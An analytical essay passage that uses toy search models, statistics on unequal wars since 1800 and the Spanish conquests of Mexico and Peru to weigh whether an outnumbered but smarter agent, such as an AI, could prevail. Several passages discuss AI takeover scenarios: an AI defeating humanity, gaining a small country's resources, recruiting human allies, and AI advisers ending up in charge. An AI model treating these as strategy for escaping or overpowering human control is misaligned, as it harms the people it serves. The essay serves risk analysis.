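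The gap is much larger if quality follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, in which most plans are mediocre but quality has no upper limit. The best of *k* plans then has an average quality of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*k*. This is 5.19 for 100 plans and 2.93 for 10, a gap of 2.26.

These distributions also differ in how a larger action space affects the smarter side's lead. If both sides examine ten times as many plans, 1,000 and 100, the smarter side still has the best plan 91% of the time. Its average lead almost disappears, shrinking to 0.009, if quality is spread evenly, but stays at about 2.3 if quality is exponential.

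The model also assumes that each side recognises its best plan. A side that examined 100 plans and then picked one at random would do no better than a side that thought of only one. Against an opponent who chose the best of 10, it would have the better plan only one time in eleven.

### Luck against the size of the advantage

The better plan does not always win. One way to represent luck is to take the quality of the smarter side's best plan, subtract the quality of the other side's best plan, and add a random number. The smarter side wins if the total is above zero. In the table, the random number follows a bell curve centred on zero, and a larger standard deviation means that luck matters more.

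| Standard deviation of luck | Smarter side's chance of winning, quality spread evenly from 0 to 1 | Smarter side's chance of winning, exponential quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 91% |
| 1 | 53% | 88% |
| 10 | 50% | 59% |
| 100 | 50% | 51% |

As luck grows large compared with the gap, the smarter side's chance of winning falls towards one half. Luck with a standard deviation of 1 makes the contest almost a coin toss when the average gap is 0.08, but makes little difference when the gap is 2.26.

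Whether the winner of a war is predictable therefore depends on both the amount of luck involved and how much better the smarter side's plan is likely to be. If an open action space contains a few outstanding plans, the smarter side's advantage may be large enough to outweigh even a great deal of luck. But luck will decide many contests if most competent plans work about equally well, even though one side almost always has the better plan.

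### Plans that decide the contest

Suppose each plan has an independent probability *p* of being decisive, meaning that it wins regardless of luck. The smarter side finds at least one decisive plan among its 100 with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^100, and its opponent finds none among its 10 with probability (1 − *p*)^10. The product is the chance that only the smarter side finds one. The table shows this chance for three values of *p*, along with the chances of the other outcomes.

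| *p* | Only the smarter side finds a decisive plan | Only its opponent does | Both do | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.4% | 0.9% | 0.1% | 89.6% |
| 0.01 | 57.3% | 3.5% | 6.1% | 33.1% |
| 0.1 | 34.9% | under 0.1% | 65.1% | under 0.1% |

When decisive plans are very rare, even the smarter side's 100 attempts will usually miss them, and something else has to settle the contest. When they are common, its opponent's 10 attempts are often enough, so both sides often find one. The smarter side benefits most in between, when it will probably find a decisive plan and its opponent probably won't. Its chance of being the only side with one peaks at about 72%, when roughly one plan in 42 is decisive.

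This gives some support to both rival claims about openness, because new actions can make decisive plans either more or less common among the plans the sides examine. If most of the new actions are useless, *p* falls. A drop from 0.01 to 0.001 would cut the smarter side's chance of being alone with a decisive plan from 57% to 9%. If many of the new actions are decisive, *p* rises, and an increase from 0.001 to 0.01 would reverse that change. A further increase to 0.1 would reduce the chance again, because the opponent would start finding decisive plans too.

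In this model, the side with 100 plans represents an agent with few resources and superior search. If it is so weak that it loses unless it alone has a decisive plan, it wins 9%, 57% or 35% of the time in the three cases. Unlike the small army in Blotto, it can be the favourite, because a decisive plan needs no troops in this model.

That assumption is generous, because many plans need money, equipment or people that the agent may not have. If the agent could use only 10 of its 100 plans, and its opponent could use all 10 of its own, the agent would have the better usable plan half the time. At *p* = 0.01, its chance of being alone with a usable decisive plan would fall from 57% to 9%.

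### What both models leave out

Both models leave out unawareness. When the smaller army in Blotto adds a battlefield, the larger army knows about it and can send troops there. A front that the larger army had never thought of would be worth much more to the smaller army.

Suppose there are eleven fields, but the commander of 100 units knows of only ten. The smaller army can take the eleventh with a single unit and use its other 19 as usual. It can expect to win at least 1.9 fields, or about 18% of the total, compared with 10% if both sides knew about all eleven. The gain would last only until the larger army discovered the extra field. In the search model, a plan's quality doesn't depend on whether the defender knows about it.

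More generally, the search model ignores how opposing plans interact. A plan to bribe a guard may be excellent against one defence and useless against another, so its quality depends on the opponent. Blotto includes this interaction, since 10 units are enough against 9 but not against 11. However, both commanders choose at the same time, whereas in many conflicts one side has to commit first.

Dunne, Garcia-Alonso and colleagues (2006), in *Managing asymmetric conflict*, argue that the order of moves can explain how poorly resourced challengers win. In their model, an established power, such as a government or a dominant company, first decides how much effort to invest. Challengers then decide how much to differ from it. Because the established power is locked in by its past investments, they can attack in ways it has not prepared for. Challengers gain this advantage by moving second, even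 if they are no smarter.

Neither model follows a conflict over time. In Blotto, a captured field brings no new troops, and in the search contest, neither side can learn from a failed plan. An agent that began with a fifth of its opponent's forces might win only one field in ten at first, but if that field contained a factory or a bank, the agent would have better odds in the next round. The larger army could also grow between rounds, and it would usually have nine fields to draw on.

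## Wars between unequal powers since 1800

In the Blotto game, an army a fifth the size of its opponent can expect to win at most a tenth of the fields. Weak countries have done better than that in real wars. The political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft tried to explain why in *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001), using a list of wars since 1800 in which one side was far more powerful than the other. Arreguín-Toft's 2005 book of the same name covers 200 such conflicts, of which the strong side won 71.5%.

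Arreguín-Toft measures a country's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces at the start of the war. A war qualifies if one side's product is at least ten times the other's. He then halves the stronger side's product because great powers usually have commitments elsewhere, so he also describes the threshold as five to one. Multiplying makes the gap look bigger than it is, since a war qualifies if one side has 3.2 times as many people and 3.2 times as many soldiers as the other. In 1965 the United States had about ten times North Vietnam's population and troops, and he puts the ratio at 53 to one, after halving and with allies included.

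The strong side in these data is thus the better-resourced side, and its record has become steadily worse.

| Period | Wars | Won by the strong side |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 88.2% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 79.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 65.1% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 48.8% |

The strong side won a large majority of these wars in the early nineteenth century, but no more than about half since 1950. Gilbert and Wells's measure of skill can also be applied to resources. For an observer who at first thinks either side equally likely to win, learning which side is strong removes about 48% of the uncertainty about the winner in the early nineteenth century, almost none since 1950, and about 14% over the whole two centuries.

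Arreguín-Toft counts stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the strong side, including the Korean War, which neither side won. The last row of the table therefore does not mean that weak sides won half of the recent wars.

### Fighting the same way or in opposite ways

Arreguín-Toft's explanation depends on how the two sides' strategies interact. A direct strategy aims to destroy the enemy's ability to fight, or to stop its army from taking territory. An indirect strategy aims to break the enemy's will. A weak side can do this through guerrilla warfare, avoiding pitched battles while slowly wearing the enemy down. A strong side can do it through what he calls barbarism, which includes killing civilians, putting them in concentration camps and bombing cities.

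If both sides fight directly or both fight indirectly, he expects the strong side to win quickly, because nothing stops it from using its greater power. If one fights directly and the other indirectly, he expects a long war that the strong side eventually abandons. The book's results fit these predictions.

| | Wars | Strong side won | Strong side did not win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same approach | 151 | 116 (76.8%) | 35 |
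| Opposite approaches | 22 | 8 (36.4%) | 14 |

The other 27 conflicts are unclassified. In the 2001 article, wars in which the two sides used opposite approaches lasted 4.9 years on average, compared with 2.7 years for the rest.

The label "same approach" is slightly misleading, since it includes wars in which a strong army attacks the civilians and terrain that guerrillas depend on. From 1830 to 1859 Russia fought the Murids, Muslim tribes of the Caucasus who ambushed its columns and disappeared into the beech forests of Chechnya. The Russians made no progress until they cut down the forests, which let them bring up heavy artillery and destroy the mountain strongholds. Felling forests was not a standard military manoeuvre, and the lack of fixed rules helped the better-resourced side here because only a side with a great deal of spare labour could have done it.

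### Vietnam

The United States sent combat troops to Vietnam in 1965. Its army was trained and equipped for a land battle in Europe, and was very good at finding large enemy units and destroying them with artillery and aircraft. At first, North Vietnam's regular army fought the Americans in large units, as in the Ia Drang valley that autumn, and usually lost.

The North's leaders studied these battles and concluded that American firepower would destroy their main units in almost any even fight. In response, they had their troops fight so close to the Americans that artillery and aircraft could not fire safely. They also put more resources into the guerrilla war in the South, where American units searched for an enemy that mostly avoided battle. The Americans' reliance on shells and bombs killed many civilians and turned others against them. Three years of bombing failed to make the North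 stop supporting the guerrillas.

The Americans adapted as well. The Phoenix programme killed many of the guerrillas' leaders, and the communists suffered heavy losses in their Tet Offensive of 1968. Arreguín-Toft considers the North militarily beaten by 1969. But the North returned to a smaller, defensive war and waited, and the United States withdrew in 1973.

The United States already knew about guerrilla warfare when it fought in Vietnam. France had lost to it there in 1954, and Mao Zedong had written a well-known book about it. The US Marines even had a promising response, stationing small units in villages to patrol outwards, but it was slow. North Vietnam gained by choosing a kind of war that the United States understood but was badly equipped to fight. It could also switch between guerrilla war and pitched battles more easily, because it had a separate force trained for each.

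### Problems with the coding

Twenty-two wars between opposite approaches is a small sample. If it were random, a standard 95% confidence interval for the strong side's success rate would run from about 20% to 57%. The whole interval is well below 76.8%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. However, the wars are not fully independent. Portugal's defeats in Guinea-Bissau and Mozambique count as two cases, although both followed from the 1974 coup in Lisbon.

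A more serious problem is that Arreguín-Toft classified the strategies after the wars ended. If the sides changed strategy during a war, he usually classified the war by the last combination. The Boer War of 1899–1902 began with British troops fighting Boer armies, then became a guerrilla war, and ended after Britain had put Boer civilians in camps where as many as 28,000 women and children died. Because of that ending, he counts it as a same-approach war that the strong side won. A strong side that keeps changing its methods until something works may therefore add a victory to the same-approach group, even if it spent years losing to an opposite approach.

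His rule for bombing is also partly circular. He classes a bombing campaign that kills civilians as a side effect as barbarism only if it continues after damage reports have cast serious doubt on whether it works. Against a direct defence, this rule places failing campaigns among the cases he expects strong sides to lose and excludes successful ones.

Some classifications are hard to decide. A footnote to the article says that Vietnam counts as a war between opposite approaches, but the list of cases at the end gives it as same-approach. The list also gives the French defeats in Indochina and Algeria and the Soviet defeat in Afghanistan as same-approach. These are among the most famous guerrilla victories of the twentieth century, and all of them count against his theory. Of the 49 wars that strong sides failed to win, 35 are in the group where he expects strong sides to succeed.

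The book's totals also depend on the end date. They add up only if the US-led invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq are counted as wins for the strong side. That was reasonable in 2005, but the Taliban retook Afghanistan in 2021.

Arreguín-Toft replies that classifying whole wars makes the test harder for his theory, because it hides the strong side's early failures. When he looked at each phase of a war separately, weak sides won 78% of the phases in which the two sides used opposite approaches and 23% of the others. This is a fair reply to the worry about the Boer War, but he still knew how each phase ended when he judged it. A better test would have historians classify the strategies from accounts that stop before the result.

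His explanation of the trend is weaker. He argues that weak sides after 1945 copied Mao's methods, while the great powers built armoured forces to fight each other. Wars in which the two sides took opposite approaches did become more common, rising from 5.9% of the total in the first half-century to 22.2% in the last. But strong sides' overall success rate fell from 88% to 49% over the same period. If they had always won 76.8% of same-approach wars and 36.4% of opposite-approach wars, the change in the mix of wars would have lowered that rate only from about 74% to 68%.

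In a review of Arreguín-Toft's *How the Weak Win Wars. A theory of asymmetric conflict* for the French Ministry of Defence, Adrien Schu argues that something other than the mix of strategies must have changed, because weak sides won 7% of wars in which both sides used the same approach between 1800 and 1849, and 32% between 1950 and 2003. Better weapons may explain the change. During the Second World War, both alliances sent rifles, mortars and machine guns to Asia and Africa and left them there, along with many people who knew how to use them. Arreguín-Toft's measure of power would miss this because it counts soldiers but not their weapons.

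### Losing the will to fight

*Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (Mack, 1975), published a quarter of a century before Arreguín-Toft's article, argued that strong countries lose such wars because of politics at home. The rebels in Algeria and Vietnam could not invade France or the United States, and neither power ran out of soldiers. France had controlled Indochina for more than sixty years with about 15,000 troops based there. After 1946 it sent nearly 200,000 and lost. The decisive defeat, at Dien Bien Phu in 1954, involved only 3% of its forces in Indochina, but the French government could no longer send more. At the peak of the American war in Vietnam, less than 0.25% of the US population was serving there as troops.

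Mack explains this by what each side had at stake. People whose country is under occupation put the war before everything else, while for the occupier it competes with schools, taxes and the next election, and becomes harder to justify with each year that passes without victory. He quotes Henry Kissinger's remark that "the guerrilla wins if he does not lose". In Algeria, the French army broke the rebels' organisation in the capital in 1957, partly through torture, and the rebels never regained the military initiative. France still left in 1962, in part because news of the torture had increased opposition to the war.

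Arreguín-Toft objects that a country's strength does not determine how much it cares about a war. Britain fought the Boers because it believed the Cape was vital to protecting India, and American leaders came to believe their country's credibility depended on South Vietnam. He adds that if a large gap in power always weakened the strong side's resolve, strong sides should have lost as often in 1820 as in 1970. In his view, public opinion turns against a war only when it takes much longer than people expected, and a mismatch between the two sides' strategies causes the delay.

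The two explanations are compatible, but Vietnam fits Mack's better. Schu observes in a review for the French Ministry of Defence that if the communists had lost the military contest by 1969, the fit between strategies cannot have decided the war. The same is true of Afghanistan, which Arreguín-Toft accepts as a counterexample to his own explanation. The Soviet army turned to attacks on civilians, which by his account should have worked against guerrillas. It did the rebels serious damage but withdrew without winning.

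Weak sides therefore owe many of their modern victories to opponents who could survive losing. Mack expected white settlers in countries such as Rhodesia to fight much harder than a distant government, because defeat threatened their whole position there. The Soviet Union, which thought its own security was at stake, crushed resistance in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. An AI trying to defeat humanity could not simply wait for people to withdraw. It might still gain a similar advantage if people did not realise how much they could lose, since Mack's argument depends on what the stronger side believes is at stake.

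### How well resources predict results

Researchers who study conflict between states usually measure relative power with the capability ratio. It compares two countries' scores on an index that combines population, urban population, steel production, energy use, military spending and troop numbers. *The Balance of Power and War*, an online textbook chapter, describes alternatives such as a country's economic output minus what its people need to survive.

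The capability ratio is a very poor predictor of who wins militarised disputes, a category that includes threats and shows of force as well as wars. Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, found that it did barely better than random guessing. They then used machine learning to build a new measure from the same data, the Dispute Outcome Expectations score, which improved on random guessing by about ten times as much. In 18 earlier studies that had used the capability ratio to account for differences in power, substituting the new score usually improved the fit to the data.

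Ten times a very small improvement can be modest, so wars are still not easy to predict. But the comparison shows that the old ratio failed partly because of how it combined the numbers. A fixed formula misses how a resource such as a large population might be decisive in one kind of dispute and useless in another.

The number of deaths in a war is also hard to predict. *Predicting the costs of war* compares forecasts of battle deaths between 1816 and 2007. The best machine-learning model improved by 25% on a forecast that used no information about the countries, and by 9% on a simple linear model.

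These results do not contradict the 71.5% success rate of strong sides in Arreguín-Toft's study, because he chose only wars with a very large gap in power. Most pairs of countries in a dispute are closer in power than that, and many disputes end without a winner. A measure can therefore be nearly useless across all disputes but still informative about the most unequal ones.

### Conflicts that never become wars

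Wars also look unpredictable because when both sides can see who would win, they have good reason not to fight. The political scientist James Fearon developed this argument in 1995. In *War Is in the Error Term*, Gartzke (1999) illustrates it with two countries that both want the same $100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each of them $20, so war is worth $30 to each on average. Any division that gives each country more than $30 is better for both than fighting.

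If one country has a 90% chance of winning, war is worth $70 to that country and minus $10 to its opponent, so the opponent would do better to hand over the entire $100. The more obvious the result, the more the weaker side should be willing to concede without a fight.

Fearon argues that wars happen mainly because countries hide how strong or determined they are and have reasons to bluff. Gartzke compares this to poker, where betting would be pointless if all the players always held the same cards and everyone knew what they were. He concludes that the offers two sides make already reflect whatever they both know, so something they do not know must tip a crisis into war. In his view, researchers can predict which crises will become wars little better than chance.

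Gartzke's comparison of war to a coin toss goes too far, even in his own example. Suppose war would cost the second country anything from nothing to $50, with every amount equally likely, and only the second country knows the figure. Gartzke has the first country assume the average cost, $25, and demand $75. The second country then fights whenever its true cost is below $25, which is half the time. But if the first country demanded $65, war would break out only 30% of the time, and its average return would rise from $52.50 to $54.50. The chance of escalation in real crises also varies with the stakes. According to IGCC's *Revenge of the Experts*, about 70% of crises that threaten something vital escalate, compared with 37% of less serious ones.

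The basic argument holds despite these objections, and it applies to any list of wars. In a chess club where two players must each pay $20 to compete for $100, novices would rarely challenge masters, and most games would be between players who each thought they had a chance. Someone who saw only the club's records would underestimate how reliably a master beats a novice.

The effect can be large. In an invented example, 1,000 disputes arise between unequal countries. In 900 of them, both sides can see that the strong side would win a war 99% of the time, and only 2% become wars. In the other 100, the strong side would win 60% of the time, and half become wars. The strong side would then win about 70% of the 68 wars, which is close to Arreguín-Toft's figure. If all 1,000 disputes had led to war, it would have won about 95%.

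Nobody knows the true numbers, and the argument assumes that the weaker side can get a settlement it can accept and trust. A people facing conquest or enslavement may fight even when defeat is nearly certain, and a government may refuse a good offer because it expects a stronger neighbour to demand more later. Nineteenth-century colonial wars probably include many such cases. If later empires stopped attacking easy targets, or weak countries became quicker to give in when they had no hope, strong sides would have won a smaller share of their wars even if nobody had become better at fighting.

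*Power, Parity, and Place (2025)* notes that researchers still disagree about whether equal or unequal power leads to more disputes, so we can't conclude that evenly matched countries fight the most. Carroll and Kenkel found that conflict was most likely when the country with the smallest share of the benefits had far more power than its rival. This fits the bargaining argument, because a powerful country with a small share has the most to gain by demanding a new division.

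Both sides can take an advantage into account only if they know about it. A country may give way after counting its enemy's soldiers, but not because of an action it has never thought of, which the enemy may prefer to keep secret. Disputes decided by visible resources should therefore be settled without war more often than disputes decided by hidden skill, determination or surprise. If so, lists of wars understate the importance of resources in conflicts generally and overstate the importance of these hidden factors.

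### Resources and skill

Arreguín-Toft's list does not measure which side was smarter. A weak side that won may have planned better, but it may also have cared more, had help from abroad, fought on familiar ground or benefited from what Clausewitz called friction. *Deficiency of Disparity* looks at the Russo-Japanese War, the war in Afghanistan from 2001 to 2021 and the war in Ukraine. It puts more weight on readiness, foreign intervention and the ability to send forces where they are needed than on abstract measures of power. These factors are not the same as skill, although a skilful government might be better at arranging them.

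Choosing a strategy that the enemy is badly prepared for looks more like skill, but that choice is not always available. Guerrillas need somewhere to hide and people willing to feed and inform them, and an army that has spent years training for one kind of war cannot quickly change to another. A weak side can also copy a successful method without being cleverer than its enemy, as many movements did with Mao's.

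The most suggestive cases are wars in which a weak side fought in the same way as its opponent and won. By Arreguín-Toft's measure, Japan was the weak side against Russia in 1904, and Israel was the weak side in the Six-Day War of 1967. Neither relied on guerrilla warfare or on its enemy gradually losing interest. Better training and planning plausibly explain these victories, but Russia was also fighting thousands of miles from its main cities, at the end of a single railway. And if historians call an army skilful because it won, its victory is not evidence that skill wins wars.

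Hoel is probably right that a lone agent with nothing could not conquer the world, but his example is far more unequal than any war on this list. Since 1950, sides with ten times their opponents' resources, or somewhat more, have failed to win about half of their wars. So an AI that had acquired the resources of a small country would not be certain to lose, even if it were no smarter than a human government.

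We can infer little from the data about how far superior intelligence could improve those odds, because the commanders on both sides were human, and even the weaker army's staff could usually understand the stronger army's plan once they had seen it. To separate skill from resources, researchers would need to measure skill before a war, perhaps from training exercises, and then compare wars in which the two sides had similar resources.

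## The Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru

Between 1519 and 1533, small companies of Spaniards helped bring down the two largest states in the Americas, whose rulers had not known that Europe existed. Some writers on AI cite these conquests as evidence that a tiny force can defeat a society by doing things that society does not expect. Many historians now reject that description, including the claim that the force was tiny.

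Hernán Cortés landed on the Mexican coast in April 1519 with about 500 men, some 15 horses and a few cannons. An alliance of three cities, usually called the Aztec Empire, dominated the region. Its capital, Tenochtitlan, stood on an island in a lake and had more than 200,000 inhabitants, who called themselves the Mexica. Cortés first fought and then joined forces with Tlaxcala, a state that had resisted the empire for decades. In November the Mexica ruler, Moctezuma, let the Spaniards and their allies into his capital.

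The following spring a larger Spanish force under Pánfilo de Narváez arrived to arrest Cortés, who had exceeded his orders. Cortés defeated Narváez and took over his men, but the Mexica then rose against the Spaniards and drove them out of the city in late June 1520. Cortés recovered in Tlaxcala, gathered more allies and returned with boats built for the lake. Tenochtitlan fell in August 1521.

Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. A plague had struck the empire, and Atahuallpa had just won a civil war against his brother Huascar. On 16 November, Pizarro ambushed and captured Atahuallpa in the highland city of Cajamarca, close to an Inca army that the Spaniards estimated at 40,000 or more. They collected a huge ransom, executed him anyway, and took the Inca capital, Cuzco, a year after the ambush. Inca rulers held out in the mountains until 1572.

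### The ambush at Cajamarca

Covey (2019), in *Reading between the Lines at Cajamarca*, describes Atahuallpa's capture as a betrayal of diplomacy rather than a battle. Pizarro's horsemen had visited the Inca camp with gifts and an offer to fight for Atahuallpa against his enemies. Atahuallpa offered them maize beer, which to the Incas meant the strangers were now his subjects, and agreed to meet Pizarro the next day. Meanwhile, the other Spaniards were placing cannons on a platform in the city's main square and hiding horsemen in the buildings around it.

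Atahuallpa arrived on a litter, with attendants who sang and cleared stones from the road. Some carried slings, but his veteran troops were not with him. A friar approached with a religious book, Atahuallpa rejected its authority, and Pizarro gave the signal to attack. Horsemen charged into the crowd while the infantry hacked at the litter-bearers until Pizarro could seize Atahuallpa. The Spaniards then massacred everyone who could not escape the square.

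The capture of Atahuallpa was mainly a rule breach. He knew that an enemy might capture a ruler, because his own generals had just captured Huascar. He also had reason to distrust the Spaniards, who had robbed and killed people on their way to him. But he seems to have relied on the customs of a diplomatic visit, and perhaps assumed that 168 men would not dare attack him so close to his army. The horses and guns were closer to an unknown mechanism, since few people in the square probably knew what cavalry would do to a packed crowd.

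The Spaniards, by contrast, were following a familiar method. Covey points out that they knew ballads in which heroes such as El Cid held noble prisoners for ransom. Spanish forces had captured the king of France in 1525, and the pope had surrendered to the Spanish king's soldiers in 1527. Both captures had brought large payments. Even so, Pizarro's men were far from sure of success. They spent the night expecting the Incas to attack first, and one witness remembered some of them wetting themselves in terror.

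Cortés claimed to have similarly taken Moctezuma captive a week after entering Tenochtitlan. The historian Camilla Townsend doubts this in *Burying the White Gods* (2003), noting that the Spaniards had only one translator to tell them what was happening and depended on the city for every meal. Cortés also had a legal motive for inventing an early surrender. The Spanish king could annex only lands that submitted voluntarily or that he won in a just war, so it helped if the Mexica had accepted the king's rule before they rebelled. One chronicler says Moctezuma was held for eighty days, which would date his arrest to April 1520, when Narváez's arrival had left Cortés with little to lose.

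In either version, taking the ruler hostage did not win the city. The Mexica expelled the Spaniards within weeks of Cortés's return from the coast. Atahuallpa's captivity was more useful, because it kept his armies back while the Spaniards collected treasure and looked for allies, but Pizarro still had to fight for Cuzco.

### Steel, ships and smallpox

Spanish weapons made a great difference in open country. According to Townsend, crossbow bolts and bullets went through the Mexica's cotton armour, while Spanish metal armour stopped most Mexica arrows. Three horses could turn a desperate fight into a rout. Cortés recorded the first Spanish death of his new campaign against Tenochtitlan only after several weeks and many battles. The same equipment helped much less in confined places. The Mexica killed between 400 and 600 Spaniards and at least a thousand Tlaxcalans on the causeways during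 the retreat of June 1520. On at least two other occasions, ambushes in narrow gorges killed more than forty people.

Ships mattered as much as weapons, because they let Cortés replace his losses. Seven arrived with men and supplies in mid-1520, and three more early the next year. The Mexica could see the ships but could not send an expedition to find out where they came from or how many more there were. Moctezuma asked learned men from across his empire to search their records for any mention of the strangers. They found none, but one man warned him that the first explorers were only scouting a route and others would follow.

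Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan only after the Mexica had driven Cortés out, so it cannot explain how he got in. It then killed many people on both sides, including Cortés's allies. In Peru, disease and civil war came before Pizarro, and the civil war left defeated nobles who were willing to work with him against Atahuallpa's supporters.

### Kokotajlo's three conquerors

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later helped write the scenario *AI 2027*, drew lessons for AI from these events. He added a third case, Afonso de Albuquerque, who set out in 1506 to control the trade of the Indian Ocean for Portugal by seizing its main ports. Afonso usually had about a thousand European soldiers. His enemies were far richer and often had more cannons than he did, and neither plague nor civil war helped him.

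Kokotajlo accepts that European technology was better but doubts that it was enough. If Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and gone home, Kokotajlo thinks the warriors would probably not have taken over Mexico, even though they knew the country far better. He thinks the conquerors also succeeded because they were better at strategy and diplomacy. They judged well when they could break a promise and whom they could win over, while their opponents often misjudged them.

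Kokotajlo attributes this skill to experience. The Portuguese had spent a century sailing along the African coast, taking ports and building forts. Spaniards had conquered the Canary Islands before they reached Mexico, and Pizarro could learn from Cortés. He concludes that a small group can sometimes take over a large region with a tiny share of its resources, only moderately better technology and strategy, and little knowledge of the place beforehand. It can even do so while its members fight each other, as Cortés and Narváez did.

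Kokotajlo suggests that an AI might therefore need only better software for drones, missile defence, hacking and propaganda, rather than anything as exotic as swarms of tiny self-copying robots. He imagines a war between people with AI advisers and people without them, after which the advisers turn out to be in charge. He also suggests that greater intelligence might give an AI the benefits that experience gave the conquerors, but the three cases can't show this because all the commanders were human.

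Some readers, including Matthew Barnett, objected that Kokotajlo had underestimated the role of disease. He at first added a caveat limiting his conclusion to times of chaos and disruption, then withdrew it after reading three long histories of the conquests. Afonso's case supports withdrawing it, but his conquest was the least complete of the three. He wanted ports rather than empires, and ships armed with cannons are especially useful for taking ports. In 1513 he failed to capture Aden, which guarded the entrance to the Red Sea.

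### Who did the fighting

The archaeologist David Carballo thinks the story of 500 Spaniards toppling an empire is a myth. His essay *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) describes what Tlaxcala contributed: tens of thousands of experienced warriors, knowledge of the country and of Mexica tactics, food, and a refuge after the Spaniards' disastrous defeat in 1520.

Cortés had other allies besides Tlaxcala, the best known. Tetzcoco, a founding member of the Aztec empire, split during the war. *The Native Conquistador* (Brian, Benton and García Loaeza, 2015) recounts how its ruler fled to Tenochtitlan while several of his brothers and half-brothers joined Cortés. One of them, Tecocoltzin, became ruler with Cortés's support and urged neighbouring towns to change sides.

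Before the final siege, Cortés counted 86 horsemen, 118 crossbowmen and gunners, and about 700 foot soldiers. According to Kirkus Reviews, the historian Matthew Restall estimates that 200 native soldiers fought alongside every Spaniard, and that together they outnumbered the enemy four or five to one. These figures imply an army of about 180,000 against perhaps 36,000 to 45,000 defenders. Estimates of both armies vary widely, and Kokotajlo allows for a Mexica force as large as 300,000. But if Restall is roughly right, the winners were the better-resourced side by the time they took the city.

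The allies also had their own plans. Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, argues that native people saw the conquest as a civil war in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary part. According to a 2019 review by Cañizares-Esguerra, Restall's later book *When Montezuma Met Cortés* argues that the Tlaxcalans chose the route to Tenochtitlan and planned the massacre at Cholula, a city on the way that had recently abandoned them for the Mexica. Restall also denies that Moctezuma was ever a prisoner. He thinks Moctezuma, who kept a famous zoo, brought the Spaniards to his capital to add them to his collections.

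Readers have good reason to distrust Cortés's account, since he had disobeyed the governor of Cuba and needed the king to forgive him. But Brian and colleagues show that native authors exaggerated too. Tlaxcala presented itself to the king as Spain's indispensable ally to win privileges, and in 1560 the town of Huexotzinco made the same claim while asking for lower taxes.

Townsend agrees that the Spaniards would have starved or died in battle without their allies, but concludes that Spanish technology held the coalition together. Cortés burned more than ten Tlaxcalan villages before Tlaxcala made peace. Late in the war, many allies left after the Mexica captured and sacrificed about forty Spaniards. By Cortés's account, they came back just after a ship had brought him more powder and crossbows. Much of this evidence comes from Cortés's own letters, which Townsend calls masterful and "loaded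 with political agendas", so we cannot tell from it to what extent the allies were following him or using him.

Kokotajlo counts recruiting so many allies as itself a sign of skill. This is fair, and an AI could recruit people too. But a small group's success is much less surprising when it joins an existing war on the side of a large army than when it conquers an empire by itself. Cortés's other expeditions also suggest that he was not exceptionally talented. Restall rates him as mediocre before Mexico and incompetent afterwards in Honduras and California.

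Tlaxcala's leaders may have overlooked a different action, that the Spaniards would take control of their own allies after winning. Carballo explains that a victorious state in central Mexico usually demanded tribute and otherwise left its subjects' government and religion alone. Spain was building an empire that controlled its subjects directly. Tlaxcala kept some self-government for the rest of the century, but the Spaniards broke treaties with their allies and took over the whole region. Spain's allies had correctly seen that the Mexica could lose, but they had much less reason to foresee this.

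### A forecast made in 1519

Someone who counted only soldiers in April 1519 would have expected Cortés to lose. Someone who also knew how many of the Aztec empire's neighbours and subjects hated it might have expected a rebellion, but could hardly have known that the Spaniards would lead it, or that Tlaxcala would fight them before joining them. Moctezuma was probably the best-informed person in Mexico. He had kept watch on the sea since the first Spanish ship appeared in 1517, and his painters recorded how many men, horses and ships Cortés had brought.

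Townsend argues that Moctezuma let the Spaniards into his capital because he knew his subjects might revolt if a battle outside it went badly or cost too many lives. The decision looks foolish only in hindsight. In July 1520, with Cortés wounded, most of his equipment lost and hundreds of his men dead, Moctezuma's successors had good reason to think they had won.

Whether the winner was predictable depends partly on whether the winner is taken to be Spain or a single expedition. Townsend believes that Cortés or some later expedition was bound to defeat the Mexica, because of the gap in technology and the endless supply of ships. This forecast about Spain over many years is much safer than one about a single company of 500 men, because Spain needed only one success to defeat the Mexica, who had to win every time. If each expedition had an independent one-in-five chance of success, a single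 one would probably fail, but there would be an 89% chance that at least one of ten would succeed. Someone in Seville who knew about the ships could have predicted Spain's eventual victory, but nobody in Tenochtitlan knew enough to predict it.

### Expeditions that failed

A list of famous conquests leaves out the commanders who failed. Kokotajlo considers this problem and argues that the conquerors did not fail many times for each success, but the record is less favourable than he suggests, as these five Spanish expeditions show.

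| Leader | Years | Region | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Francisco Hernández de Córdoba | 1517 | Yucatán | Maya warriors killed about half of his 110 men, and he died of his wounds |
| Juan Ponce de León | 1521 | Florida | Local warriors fatally wounded him, and his colonists left |
| Pánfilo de Narváez | 1527–1528 | Florida | About 300 men marched inland, and only four of them ever reached Mexico |
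| Pedro de Alvarado | 1534–1535 | Northern Inca lands | Many of his party died in the snow, and he found that a rival had got there first |
| Hernando de Soto | 1539–1543 | South-eastern North America | He and about half of his 600 men died, and the survivors left no colony |

The list is too short and selective to give a success rate, and *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck, 2024) recounts that Alvarado lost the race to other Spaniards. But the list does test the idea that experience explains the conquests. Alvarado had been one of Cortés's captains. De Soto had led the horsemen who visited Atahuallpa's camp, and he landed in Florida with more than three times as many men as Pizarro had at Cajamarca.

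De Soto also used Pizarro's method, taking one chief after another hostage as he travelled. In 1540 one of these chiefs, Tascalusa, led him to the walled town of Mabila, where thousands of warriors were hiding in the houses. The Spaniards fought their way out and burned the town, but lost much of their equipment. Townsend counts de Soto's campaign among the European victories over larger native forces, but although the Spaniards won this battle, the expedition as a whole was not a victory.

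Florida and the lands to the north had no empire to take over. A conqueror who replaced the ruler of Tenochtitlan or Cuzco gained roads, storehouses and subjects used to paying tribute, while a captured chief in Alabama could deliver only a few villages and some maize. The methods that worked in Mexico and Peru depended on an opponent with central institutions to seize and many enemies to recruit.

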